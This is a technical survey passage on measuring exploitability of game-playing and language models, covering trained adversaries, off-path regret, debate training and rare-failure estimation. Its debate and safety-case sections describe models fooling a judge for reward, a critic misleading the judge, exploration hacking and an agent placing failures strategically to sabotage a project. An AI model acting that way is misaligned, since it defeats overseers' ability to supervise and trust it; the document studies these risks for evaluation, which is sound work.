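Testers often rate a game-playing model by its results against a fixed set of opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can give high scores to brittle agents, which exploit the quirks of those opponents but remain easy to exploit themselves.

Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for exact calculation. They trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method (one that adjusts a model to earn more reward) and had it play against a near-equilibrium strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.72 units a game, only about 30% of the roughly 2.39 it would have lost to a best response. A player who acts at random would lose slightly less than 2.39 to its own best response.

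A perfect player can miss an opponent's weakness because an equilibrium strategy protects against loss but isn't designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability ties on average even with someone who always plays rock. Programs can play Connect Four perfectly, but *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) treats matches against such a program as insufficient evidence of how exploitable a learner is. The paper instead uses the program's scores for each move to build an opponent that takes advantage of the learner's errors.

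A low training error doesn't rule out exploitability either. Bergerault and colleagues study models that learn by copying experts who play an equilibrium. In one of their examples, two players who receive the same rewards move between three positions. The copies visit each position exactly as often as the experts do, so an error measure that compares visits is 0. But the experts earn 2/3 of a point per step on average and the copies lose 1, so one player could gain 5/3 per step by switching alone. Comparing actions as well as positions fixes the problem in this example, but not in situations the experts never enter, which the next section covers. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that if each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do, a small enough copying error guarantees low exploitability.

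### Training an opponent against a frozen model

In a small game, a computer can work through every possible course of play and find an exact best response. This is impossible in the two-player, no-limit version of Texas hold'em poker, which has about $10^{160}$ decision points. However, once a tester fixes the model's strategy, the model becomes part of the opponent's surroundings. The opponent then faces a problem with only one learner, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The procedure has five steps:

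1. Freeze the model with the settings it will have in use, including how long it may search or reason before acting.
2. Decide what the opponent may observe, such as the model's actions, its probabilities for each action or its parameters.
3. Train a new opponent to score as highly as possible against the frozen model, from several random starts and preferably with more than one method.
4. Select the best opponent and measure its score in new games.
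5. Report its gain over the value of the game, the standard error, and how much training it took to reach each level of gain.

Step 4 uses new games because the highest of several noisy scores usually overestimates the true score. The access chosen in step 2 also affects the result. For instance, Timbers and colleagues let their poker opponents use the frozen model's probabilities while planning, which few real opponents could do.

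Recent work repeats this procedure during training to see whether exploitability falls. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent for 10,000 updates against each saved version of an agent, in games too large to calculate exploitability exactly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does the same for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a three-player game, the trained opponent's reward dropped to about 0.25 units a round against later versions of the agent.

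### Why the result is a lower bound

A trained opponent uses one particular strategy $\hat\sigma_2$, and no strategy can outscore the best response:

$$u_2(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2) - v_2 \;\le\; \max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) - v_2 = \mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1).$$

Suppose an opponent has trained only briefly against the rock-heavy player and plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. It gains $0.6\times0.3-0.4\times0.1=0.14$ a round, less than half of the 0.3 it would gain by always playing paper. Apart from sampling error, the model can lose at least as much as the measured gain, and training the opponent further may reveal a larger loss.

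Timbers and colleagues ran their method on players whose exploitability they could calculate, to test how much of it a trained opponent misses. The table shows the share of that exploitability a neural-network opponent found.

| Game | Frozen player | Share of exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Acts at random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained agent | 93% |
| Liar's dice | Trained agent | 97% |
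| Texas hold'em, few bet sizes | Always folds | 100% |
| Texas hold'em, few bet sizes | Acts at random | 99% |
| Texas hold'em, few bet sizes | Always calls | 69% |

Even against a player who only calls, the method missed almost a third of the possible gain. An older, poker-specific method found 99% of the possible gain against that player but only 65% against the random player. The gain each method finds is a lower bound on the possible gain, so a tester who runs several methods can report the highest result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses the highest gain found by three learned opponents. On most of its tasks, the other two reached at least 97% of the best one's gain, and further training made no difference. A low figure is therefore unlikely to come from a bad training run, but all three opponents could still have missed the same weakness.

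A failure to exploit the model is much weaker evidence than a success. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against several versions of a chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The opponents beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the opponents failed against the later versions because they started from random play and never won a game, so they had no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the later versions were sound.

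Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. The opponents for chess and Go took a day on 68 specialised processors. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute, while the learned approximation takes 150 seconds, so training an opponent makes sense only when an exact calculation is infeasible.

### The cost of finding a weakness

Exploitability alone would not distinguish a strong chess program with one obscure losing line from a program that always resigns. If both play predictably, a best response beats either one every game. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it wins.

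Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used this measure to test whether training a model against a whole population of opponents makes it harder to exploit. In earlier experiments, opponents had beaten simulated robots trained by self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, after only 3% as much training as those robots had received. In a game where one robot tries to block the other's path, some opponents won by falling over and curling up, which made the other robot lose its balance.

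In Laser Tag, a game in which two players try to hit each other with a light beam, the models trained for 25 million steps. New opponents overtook the self-play models after training for fewer than 15 million steps on average, and took almost twice as long to overtake a model trained against 80 opponents. However, training that model and its 80 opponents used 81 times as much computation as self-play. In a second game, two training opponents worked as well as sixteen.

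The comparison also depended on how long the new opponents trained. With enough training, they beat the population-trained models on average, while their results against the self-play models got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play models was unstable. Population training looks like an improvement if opponents are limited to 15 million steps, but not if they are allowed 50 million. A tester should therefore publish the opponent's gain after several different amounts of training, instead of a single figure for how much training the opponent needs.

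The amount of training an attacker needs to find a weakness also depends on the training method. A better method can find the same weakness with less training, so the figure describes how well the model resists known attack methods. It can still be useful if attackers have limited access. Czempin and Gleave point out that a developer who limits the rate of queries also limits how much an attacker can train against the model.

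### Exploits in Go

The best-known case of a strong average hiding a serious weakness is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent wasn't good at Go and won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. It also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the same strategy to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

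KataGo learned mainly from games against itself. Although each side in self-play keeps looking for ways to win, the program meets only the positions that its own style of play leads to, and a strange opponent can create others. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in versions of KataGo that had trained specifically to resist the attack. Researchers have since studied defences for these programs, as in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

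Timbers and colleagues had also found an exploit in Go, against an agent they trained themselves. It worked however long the agent searched before each move, although it took much longer to find when the agent searched longer. Their exploit is less convincing because the opponent won under the experiment's rules through the way computer Go programs count stones at the end of a game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the win to the agent, so the flaw would hardly matter in a game between people.

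### Language models as players

A language model can play a game through text, so the same measure applies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six current models play a game with two actions per player. The row player (Row) wants to match the column player (Column), who wants to avoid a match. Every prize is $u$ or $2u$ dollars except Row's prize when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, which is $ku$. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$. Raising $k$ doesn't change Row's equilibrium strategy, which depends only on Column's prizes.

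All six models still responded to their own prize when they could reason before answering. At $k=8$ they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the human subjects in an earlier experiment. At $k=2$ their overall shares were close to the equilibrium half, but the models were not choosing at random. Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so its choices split evenly. A column player who knew the order could predict every choice and earn $2u$, a third more than the equilibrium $1.5u$.

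To measure the gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, found the opponent's best action against the first half, and scored that action against the second. Using the same replies for both steps would have exaggerated the gain. Even when the models could request random numbers, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster could not distinguish the gain from zero.

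With the random-number tool, every model, including the four exploitable ones, closely followed probabilities that Foster specified. But in the game, some models stopped requesting random numbers as Row's prize rose. Gemma 4 requested them in 98% of decisions at $k=2$ and in 7% at higher values of $k$. A tester who measured only whether a model can randomise would have missed this change.

Most dealings between language models are not zero-sum, since two negotiating agents can both do well or both do badly. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues studied such situations in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), including one where two agents exchange messages and then propose how to split some coins. They found that a small model trained only to raise its own score could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily. They also trained agents to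 cooperate while punishing greed, and an opponent training against a frozen version of such an agent could not exploit it. In these games, an opponent's higher score may come from a deal that benefits both sides, so testers also have to report what the model lost.

### When the opponent chooses the inputs

For a classifier, the opponent's move is to choose the input. Let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions of an input $x$ that the opponent may use, all with the same correct answer $y$. The loss under the strongest attack is

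$$L_A(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

and the counterpart of exploitability is $L_A(f)-\min_g L_A(g)$, where $g$ ranges over all available models. The second term plays the role of the value of the game. If even the most robust model makes errors on 30% of attacked images, a model with 35% errors is giving away only 5 percentage points. Nobody knows this minimum for realistic images. The UAR score described earlier uses a substitute, the accuracy of models trained specifically against the attack.

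For a language model, the opponent writes prompts and earns a point whenever the reply breaks a stated rule. The most robust possible model is again unknown, so testers usually report the attack's success rate without subtracting anything. This rate is a lower bound on the worst case for the same reason as in Go. The failure rate on ordinary messages can be a second reference. If a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 20% of a trained opponent's messages, the average is a poor guide to how the model behaves under attack.

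Scoring is harder than in a board game because a person or another model has to decide whether each reply broke the rule. An opponent that trains against an automatic judge may learn to trigger the judge's mistakes, much as the Go opponent exploited the way stones were counted, so someone should read a sample of the successful attacks. If enough searching can make almost any language model fail, as with the jailbreaks discussed earlier, the worst case over all prompts gives almost every model the same score. To compare models, evaluators then have to measure how much searching an attack takes or limit the prompts it can use.

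### Adversarial training as a game

Developers can use the opponent's successes as new training data, as in the adversarial training of image classifiers described earlier. If they alternate between attacking and retraining, the process may not reach an equilibrium, even though each side plays a best response to the other's latest move.

In rock-paper-scissors, training a player against an opponent that exploits it can make it more exploitable. If developers train the rock-heavy player against the opponent that always plays paper, it learns to play scissors every time. It now beats that opponent, but its exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 1. The next opponent plays rock, the player switches to paper, and the cycle continues without bringing the player any closer to the equilibrium.

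*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a similar cycle can occur in simple classifiers. These classifiers sort inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, by adding up weighted features. In the paper's experiment with artificial data, one feature gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. About 2,000 weaker features each average 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and the attacker can shift each by up to 0.02.

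If a model gives a weak feature positive weight, the attacker gains by shifting the feature's average in class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. Retraining on the shifted data makes the weight negative, because the feature now points the other way. The attacker then shifts the feature in the opposite direction, raising its average to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough weak features, the model as a whole never converges.

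An equilibrium exists, and its classifier is robust. The attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly 0.01, so that the feature averages 0 in both classes and carries no information. The model then gives the feature no weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. In the experiment, alternating training produced a model with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The strongest attack on this kind of model has a simple formula, so the worst-case loss can be minimised directly, which gave about 70% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked data.

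The proof assumes a linear classifier and two sides that fully optimise in every round. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods produced similarly robust models when the classifier took only one small training step per round. With two steps, the accuracy of alternating training under attack dropped by about 10 percentage points, and with three it dropped by almost 20. Developers who train in small steps may therefore avoid much of the problem. Keeping earlier opponents in the training mix also helps in rock-paper-scissors, since no single action beats all three. Piche and colleagues applied this idea by having agents play against saved versions of themselves.

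In all these cases, success against the opponent used in training is weak evidence about how exploitable the model is. To measure that, a tester has to train a new opponent against the repaired model.

### Implausible worst cases

A weakness that a best response exploits is more worth removing when someone can profit from the model's failure, because that person will look for unusual inputs on purpose. The exploit against KataGo was strange, yet people could learn to use it. When the inputs come from people with no interest in making the model fail, the best response may depend on behaviour that the model will never encounter, such as an opponent that curls up on the floor. Removing a weakness that nobody would trigger wastes effort and may make the model worse at its ordinary work.

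A tester can answer the objection by limiting the opponent to plausible behaviour. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, do this by letting the attacker control the other player only part of the time. At each step, the other player follows its normal strategy $\hat\pi$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the attacker's strategy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

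$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\pi + \varepsilon\,\tilde\pi .$$

The model faces its usual partner when $\varepsilon=0$ and an unrestricted opponent when $\varepsilon=1$. If the partner in rock-paper-scissors deliberately plays paper in 10% of rounds and chooses uniformly at random in the rest, the rock-heavy player loses 0.03 a round, compared with 0.3 against an opponent that always plays paper.

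The loss can grow faster in longer games because an early disturbance affects everything that follows. Liu and colleagues prove that the attacker can change the model's total score by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where each step earns between 0 and 1 and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. For $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$. No total can exceed 100, so the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. Limiting the attacker also doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. In simulated sumo wrestling, Liu and colleagues' limited attackers won as often as unrestricted ones while behaving much less conspicuously.

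For prompts, the tester can require every input to pass the earlier plausibility test, or let the opponent make any input at most $B$ times as common as expected, the same limit as in the earlier guarantee about held-out loss. Under that limit, the opponent can raise the average loss at most to the average on the worst $1/B$ of inputs. If a model fails on a share $r$ of inputs, its highest possible failure rate is $Br$, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if $r$ is 0.1%, the opponent can raise the failure rate to 1% with $B=10$ and to 100% with $B=1{,}000$. A tester can calculate this from an ordinary test set without training an opponent, but the result covers only the failures in that set, while a trained opponent can find new ones.

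Any such limit is a judgement about who will use or attack the model, and a limit that is too strict will hide real weaknesses. Reporting the opponent's gain at several limits lets readers choose the one that fits their situation. A bank might choose a limit that reflects what a determined fraudster could do, while the developer of a phone keyboard could reasonably choose one closer to ordinary use.

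## Equilibrium conditions for situations training never reaches

A Nash equilibrium is defined by the players' average scores, which include only the situations that arise in play. A player's response in an off-path situation, one that never arises while all players follow their current strategies, doesn't affect that player's score. The response can therefore be terrible without breaking the equilibrium, and training on the players' own games won't correct it.

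### The entry game

The standard example is a market-entry game associated with the economist Reinhard Selten. A new firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either starts a price war or accommodates the entrant.

| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
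| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the incumbent's strategy is to fight any entry, and the entrant stays out. The entrant would lose 1 by entering. The incumbent gets 2, and would still get 2 if it planned to accommodate instead, because the entrant stays out. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and a tester could watch them play a thousand games without seeing a mistake. If the tester forces the entrant to enter, the incumbent fights and gets −1, when accommodating would have given it 1. Its regret, the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best available, is $1-(-1)=2$.

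Let $e$ be the probability that the entrant enters and $p$ the probability that the incumbent then fights. The incumbent's average payoff is

$$2(1-e) + e(1-2p).$$

An incumbent that always fights earns $2e$ less per game than one that always accommodates. As entry becomes rare, this difference shrinks towards 0, and so does the pressure on the incumbent to change.

Whether the threat survives training depends on how quickly entry dies out. In a simple model of learning called the replicator equation, each player gradually shifts towards the action that earns more:

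$$\frac{de}{dt} = e(1-e)(1-2p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -2e\,p(1-p).$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $p(1-p)/(1-e)^2$ stays constant during learning. If the incumbent starts out fighting 90% of the time and the entrant enters 10% of the time, the constant is $0.09/0.81\approx0.111$. Entry then dies out, but the incumbent would still fight about 87% of the time. If the entrant instead starts by entering half of the time, the incumbent meets enough entries to learn to accommodate, and the entrant ends up always entering. With the same initial fighting rate, the outcome changes at a starting entry rate of 40%. Two training runs with the same rules can therefore end in different equilibria, and the incumbent scores higher in the one where it keeps the bad response of fighting.

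### Stricter equilibrium conditions

Selten proposed two conditions that rule out the empty threat. The first, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is the part of a game that follows a point at which every player knows what has happened so far. The incumbent does better by accommodating after entry, so a strategy of fighting fails this condition.

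Subgame perfection has little force in games like poker, where hidden cards mean that few points in a hand qualify as the start of a subgame. Selten's later condition, trembling-hand perfection, handles these games by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. A set of strategies $\sigma$ satisfies it if there is a sequence $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ that converges to $\sigma$, in which every available action has a positive probability, and

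$$\sigma_i \text{ is a best response to } \sigma_{-i}^k \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } k,$$

where $\sigma_{-i}^k$ stands for the other players' strategies. For a player who moves several times, the condition applies at each decision separately. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability $\delta$, fighting costs the incumbent $2\delta$ on average. That is more than 0 however small $\delta$ is, so the incumbent should accommodate.

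In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, called self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs only have to be correct about what it observes in play. Suppose the incumbent would accommodate, but the entrant believes it would fight and stays out. The entrant could gain 1 by entering, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. It is self-confirming, because the entrant never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

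Training on a model's own play most resembles a self-confirming equilibrium. The games provide evidence only about the situations the players reach, so even a training run that has fully converged may leave the model with false expectations about the rest. Developers often make models take random actions during training, which brings training closer to the trembling-hand condition, but only if the random actions continue for long enough and cover the situations that matter. An agent that writes text has so many possible messages that random variation will hardly ever produce most of them.

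A neural network generalises from situations it has seen, so its off-path responses are not arbitrary. For example, it might accommodate an entrant because it learned to avoid price wars in other markets. The network's inductive bias determines these responses, rather than the equilibrium conditions.

### Measuring off-path regret

The test that follows from the entry game is to put the model in situations its own play doesn't reach and measure what it loses there. For player $i$ in situation $h$, with the other players' strategies fixed, the regret is

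$$R_i(h) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h) - u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid h),$$

where $u_i(\cdot\mid h)$ is the average score from $h$ onwards. A tester can estimate it in five steps:

1. Run the model with its usual partners and record how often each kind of situation arises.
2. Take a situation from these runs and replace one player's action with a legal one that it rarely or never chooses.
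3. Let the model continue from there many times, and average its scores.
4. Try other responses from the same point, or train a new player to start there, and take the best average, measured on fresh runs.
5. Report the difference, together with how often the situation arose in step 1.

A purchasing agent might tell every seller that it will walk away unless the price falls. If the sellers in its training always give in, its training record doesn't show what it would do if one refused. A tester can find out by writing a refusal into the conversation and letting the agent continue. If the agent then abandons a purchase worth \$500 to its owner over a \$20 difference, its regret is \$480, even though its record in training is perfect.

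Like measured exploitability, the measured regret is a lower bound. It also depends on how the other players continue. They have no training in the situation either, so a response can look good just because they handle it badly. This can't happen in the entry game, because the game ends with the incumbent's move. In longer games, the tester can repeat the measurement with several different players, including one trained from that situation onwards. There are far too many off-path situations to try them all, so the tester has to choose among them by considering who would cause each one and why, as in the earlier test of plausibility.

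High off-path regret isn't always a fault. An incumbent that can prove in advance that it will fight keeps the entrant out and earns 2, instead of the 1 it earns when the entrant expects it to accommodate. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another part of its research agenda, suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow a standard for AI systems that can credibly signal commitments, for instance by sharing some of their code. The tester therefore needs to know whether the other side can verify the threat. If it can't, a model that would carry out the threat gains no credibility and takes the loss whenever someone challenges it.

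### Debate and its equilibrium

The same gap between an equilibrium and a training run affects debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Two models argue about the answer to a question before a human or AI judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Supporters of debate hope that the winning strategy is to tell the truth. Proofs that truth-telling wins are about an equilibrium of the debate, so they apply to a trained model only if training has come close to one.

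*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed of these proofs. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem. The paper addresses a way of cheating in earlier forms of debate. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number. He has to pick a range to dispute and will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

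In the new version, Bob only gives a probability to each of Alice's claims. Alice then chooses one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and her gain is proportional to the size of the error. With $q$ ranges, Bob can give each claim a $1/q$ chance of being false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can rarely identify an error larger than $1/q$.

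The proof requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts must not greatly change the conclusion. If each part's answer changes with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\delta$. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4.

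### Why training has to come so close

Let $\gamma$ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly, $d$ the depth of the debate and $V$ Alice's average payoff. According to the theorem, an honest Alice can earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, where $\varepsilon$ allows for questions on which her argument is unstable or beyond her ability. Against an Alice who is wrong on a share $\gamma$, a suitable Bob can hold her to $(1-\gamma+\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. If neither player can gain more than $\alpha$ by switching, then

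$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} - \alpha \;\le\; V \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma+\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}} + \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma \le 3\varepsilon + 2\alpha\rho^{d+1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the error rate is below $5\varepsilon$, which is the published result.

With $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\rho^{d+1}$ is 256. To keep errors below 5%, $\alpha$ has to be under 0.00004, in a game where the reward for the last round alone can be as high as 1. If training stops when a player could still gain 0.001, the bound on the error rate is 54%. At 0.002 the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. A debate can therefore appear to have converged by any ordinary standard and still be too far from equilibrium for the theorem to give a useful bound.

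Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) replies to it. Their definition requires Bob to have a near-best reply to every strategy Alice could adopt, including those she never uses. This is subgame perfection for a game in which Bob moves second. The proof requires only a weaker condition, because an honest Alice does well against any Bob. Bob must reply well to the strategy Alice learned in training, and no other strategy available to Alice would earn her noticeably more.

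Training can fail on either count. If Alice's first attempts at honest arguments are clumsy and lose, she may stop making them, much as the entrant stops entering, and never learn that good ones would win. The proof constructs a suitable Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so it can't be used to train him on the questions debate is meant for. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to a best response.

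They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, since it stays below a known threshold if she can't support her answers. This works only if Bob is strong, because a high payoff against a weak Bob may just mean that he misses her errors.

### Evidence of convergence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The case's first main claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, which they would support partly by showing that further training brings diminishing returns. But returns also diminish when a model is stuck, or when it deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce, which they call exploration hacking. They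 consider exploration hacking the main obstacle and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob was already close to a best response. This is the frozen-opponent test from the previous section, and it covers only Bob's half of the equilibrium. To cover Alice's half, a tester would have to freeze Bob and train new Alices against him, starting some of them from honest arguments. A steady win rate is much weaker evidence of equilibrium, because it can stay constant while both players keep changing in step.

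The largest recent experiment gives indirect evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw solutions without criticism, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a comparison model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak for many more training steps, which helps developers who don't know the correct answers and so can't tell when to stop.

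One would hope to see stable accuracy near an honest equilibrium, but it doesn't measure how much either player could gain by switching strategies. The experiment also shows that a debate can settle on the wrong outcome. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The early runs might still have done well on a convergence test, since a critic that always wins has nothing to gain by changing. Convergence is therefore useful evidence only alongside a check that the judge rewards correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

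AISI's open questions include whether learning theory can be used to detect that models are at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training converges to honesty.

### The remaining fraction of cases

Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the questions used in training (or $1-5\varepsilon$, in the notation above), and the theorem doesn't identify the rest.

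Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 0.1% (10 on average) are bad, and it can sabotage a project only by acting badly at three particular steps. If its errors are independent and random, the chance of sabotage is one in a billion, but an agent that can control where its errors fall needs only three of them. UK AISI calls strategic control of failures the worst case for safety, and notes that standard learning theory treats failures as random.

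Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and restrict their argument to uses in which serious damage would require many bad actions. They would also keep training the model during use, so that the error rate doesn't drift as the questions change, and accept a research paper from it only if the paper passes several separate debates. Repeating the debate catches errors that the judge sometimes misses, but not those it always misses. They call the argument "not strong with current techniques".

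### Unlimited profit at limited risk

UK AISI calls results like the debate theorem asymptotic guarantees because they show that a property holds once a process has had enough data, training time and capacity. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets an asymptotic standard for a reasoner's beliefs. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. As with the arbitrage metric for forecasts, the probabilities act as prices. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true, and traders may buy or sell shares at the reasoner's price.

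Let $T_i$ be what a trader buys and sells on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and $D_n$ the set of statements proved by day $n$. A world $\mathbb{W}$ is an assignment of true or false to every statement, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ contains the worlds that fit what has been proved so far by the rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of possible values of its holdings,

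$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible loss is bounded and its possible gain is not. The logical induction criterion is that no trader can do this if it works out its orders for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet it.

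Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader can never be down more than \$49.50, the amount it has paid by day 99. From day 100 onwards every share is worth \$1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, and the reasoner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose it spends \$5 on 10 shares in one statement at 20 cents each and 10 in another at 30 cents each. If a proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least \$10. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase for ever. The criterion therefore penalises contradictions between answers as well as wrong answers, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that any reasoner that meets it has probabilities that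 become fully consistent in the limit.

However, the criterion can't be used to score a finite record. If the reasoner keeps the price at 50 cents for a million days and then raises it to \$1, the trader's profit stops at \$500,000. Because that profit is finite, the mistake doesn't violate the criterion. Any finite list of answers, good or bad, could begin a sequence that meets the criterion or one that doesn't.

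A model whose parameters no longer change gives the same probabilities every day, so to avoid exploitation it would have to give every theorem a probability of 1 and every disprovable statement a probability of 0. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for all of arithmetic. Every frozen model therefore fails the criterion, so the criterion can't distinguish good frozen models from bad ones.

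A tester can make this idea finite by fixing a list of traders, a number of questions and a maximum loss, then reporting the largest profit per dollar at risk. In the first example, the trader is \$500 ahead after 1,000 days and never risked more than \$49.50, a return of about 10 to 1. This score can rank models, but it is only a lower bound, and the theorems about logical inductors don't apply to it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because its good properties hold only in the limit, or after a time they can bound only poorly.

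## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

The debate theorem allows a small share of wrong answers, and the size of that share matters a great deal for a system that people use millions of times. The direct way to measure it is to count failures in a sample, but when failures are rare, the count is usually zero.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is $r$, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^n$. At 95% confidence, a tester can reject every rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

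$$(1-r)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests the limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering it to one failure in ten million would take 30 million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

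The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 prompts are 100 situations in 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, there are only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a judge model misses half of them, the limit for 3,000 independent tests doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If a model fails once in a million replies and the judge wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged replies are fine.

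Even when some failures occur, the estimate improves slowly. With $n$ tests and a failure rate of $r$, its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{nr}$, so reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures. To estimate lower rates without millions of tests, testers need evidence other than the failure count, such as how close the model came to failing, what happened inside the model, or whether another model gave the same answer. Using any of these requires an assumption about how it relates to the failure rate, in place of the missing observations.

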